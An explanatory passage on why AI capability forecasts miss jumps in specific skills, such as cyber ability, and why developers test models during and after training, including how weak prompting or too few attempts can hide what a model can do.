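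In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trends it had measured in cyber skills. Yet an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, stayed near its own trend.

These findings are compatible because an average can hide a large change in one skill. If a model beats the forecast by 30 points on one of 40 tests and matches it on the rest, its average is only 0.75 points above the forecast. Gadre and colleagues, whose data Lourie and colleagues later re-examined, also found that average scores over dozens of tests scaled more predictably than scores on individual tests.

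How well earlier models can predict such a jump depends on what caused it. If a developer trained a model specifically on cyber tasks, earlier models without that training would be a poor guide. If the skill instead came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, earlier scores in those areas might have given some warning. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the jump alone.

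### Skills that nobody has tested

Loss and broad averages are easier to predict than any particular skill, whether it is one researchers have named or one nobody has thought to test. Forecasts of loss and averages help in planning a training run, but they are a poor guide to whether the model will be able to do a specific task.

How well researchers can forecast a specific skill depends on what smaller models can already do. If smaller models succeed occasionally, researchers can count the successes and extrapolate. If they never succeed, fine-tuning or expert solutions may still reveal progress. Researchers must also allow for differences between random seeds.

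If a skill has never been tested, there are no scores to extrapolate. The general factors that Ruan and colleagues found help somewhat, because a model that improves on most known tests will probably improve at many other things too. But those factors come from existing tests, and a skill unlike any of them could develop differently. Learning a rare skill also might not noticeably change the overall loss.

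### Why developers keep testing

Developers therefore have good reason to test models during and after training instead of relying on forecasts made beforehand. A model halfway through its training text has used half its compute, so a forecast made at that point only has to cover a twofold increase in compute. That is close to the shortest range at which Snell and colleagues' method worked. Tests after training can also catch changes that post-training introduces.

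These tests can still miss abilities if testers are poor at elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show what it can do. They might use a poor prompt, allow too few attempts or withhold tools that a user would have. In a pilot experiment by Hu and colleagues, four small models appeared to fail most problems in two difficult sets when they gave only one answer to each. With up to 10,000 random attempts, they solved most of them at least once. Such rare successes may have little practical value unless a user can check answers automatically and keep the ones that work.

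Fine-tuning a model can reveal more than prompting it. Some of the models that Snell and colleagues studied did no better than guessing when prompted, but clearly better after fine-tuning. Developers who tested them only with prompts would have missed how close the models were to having the ability. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brought out something the models could already do or taught them something new. The distinction may matter little to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, since anyone who has the weights and suitable examples can fine-tune the model too.
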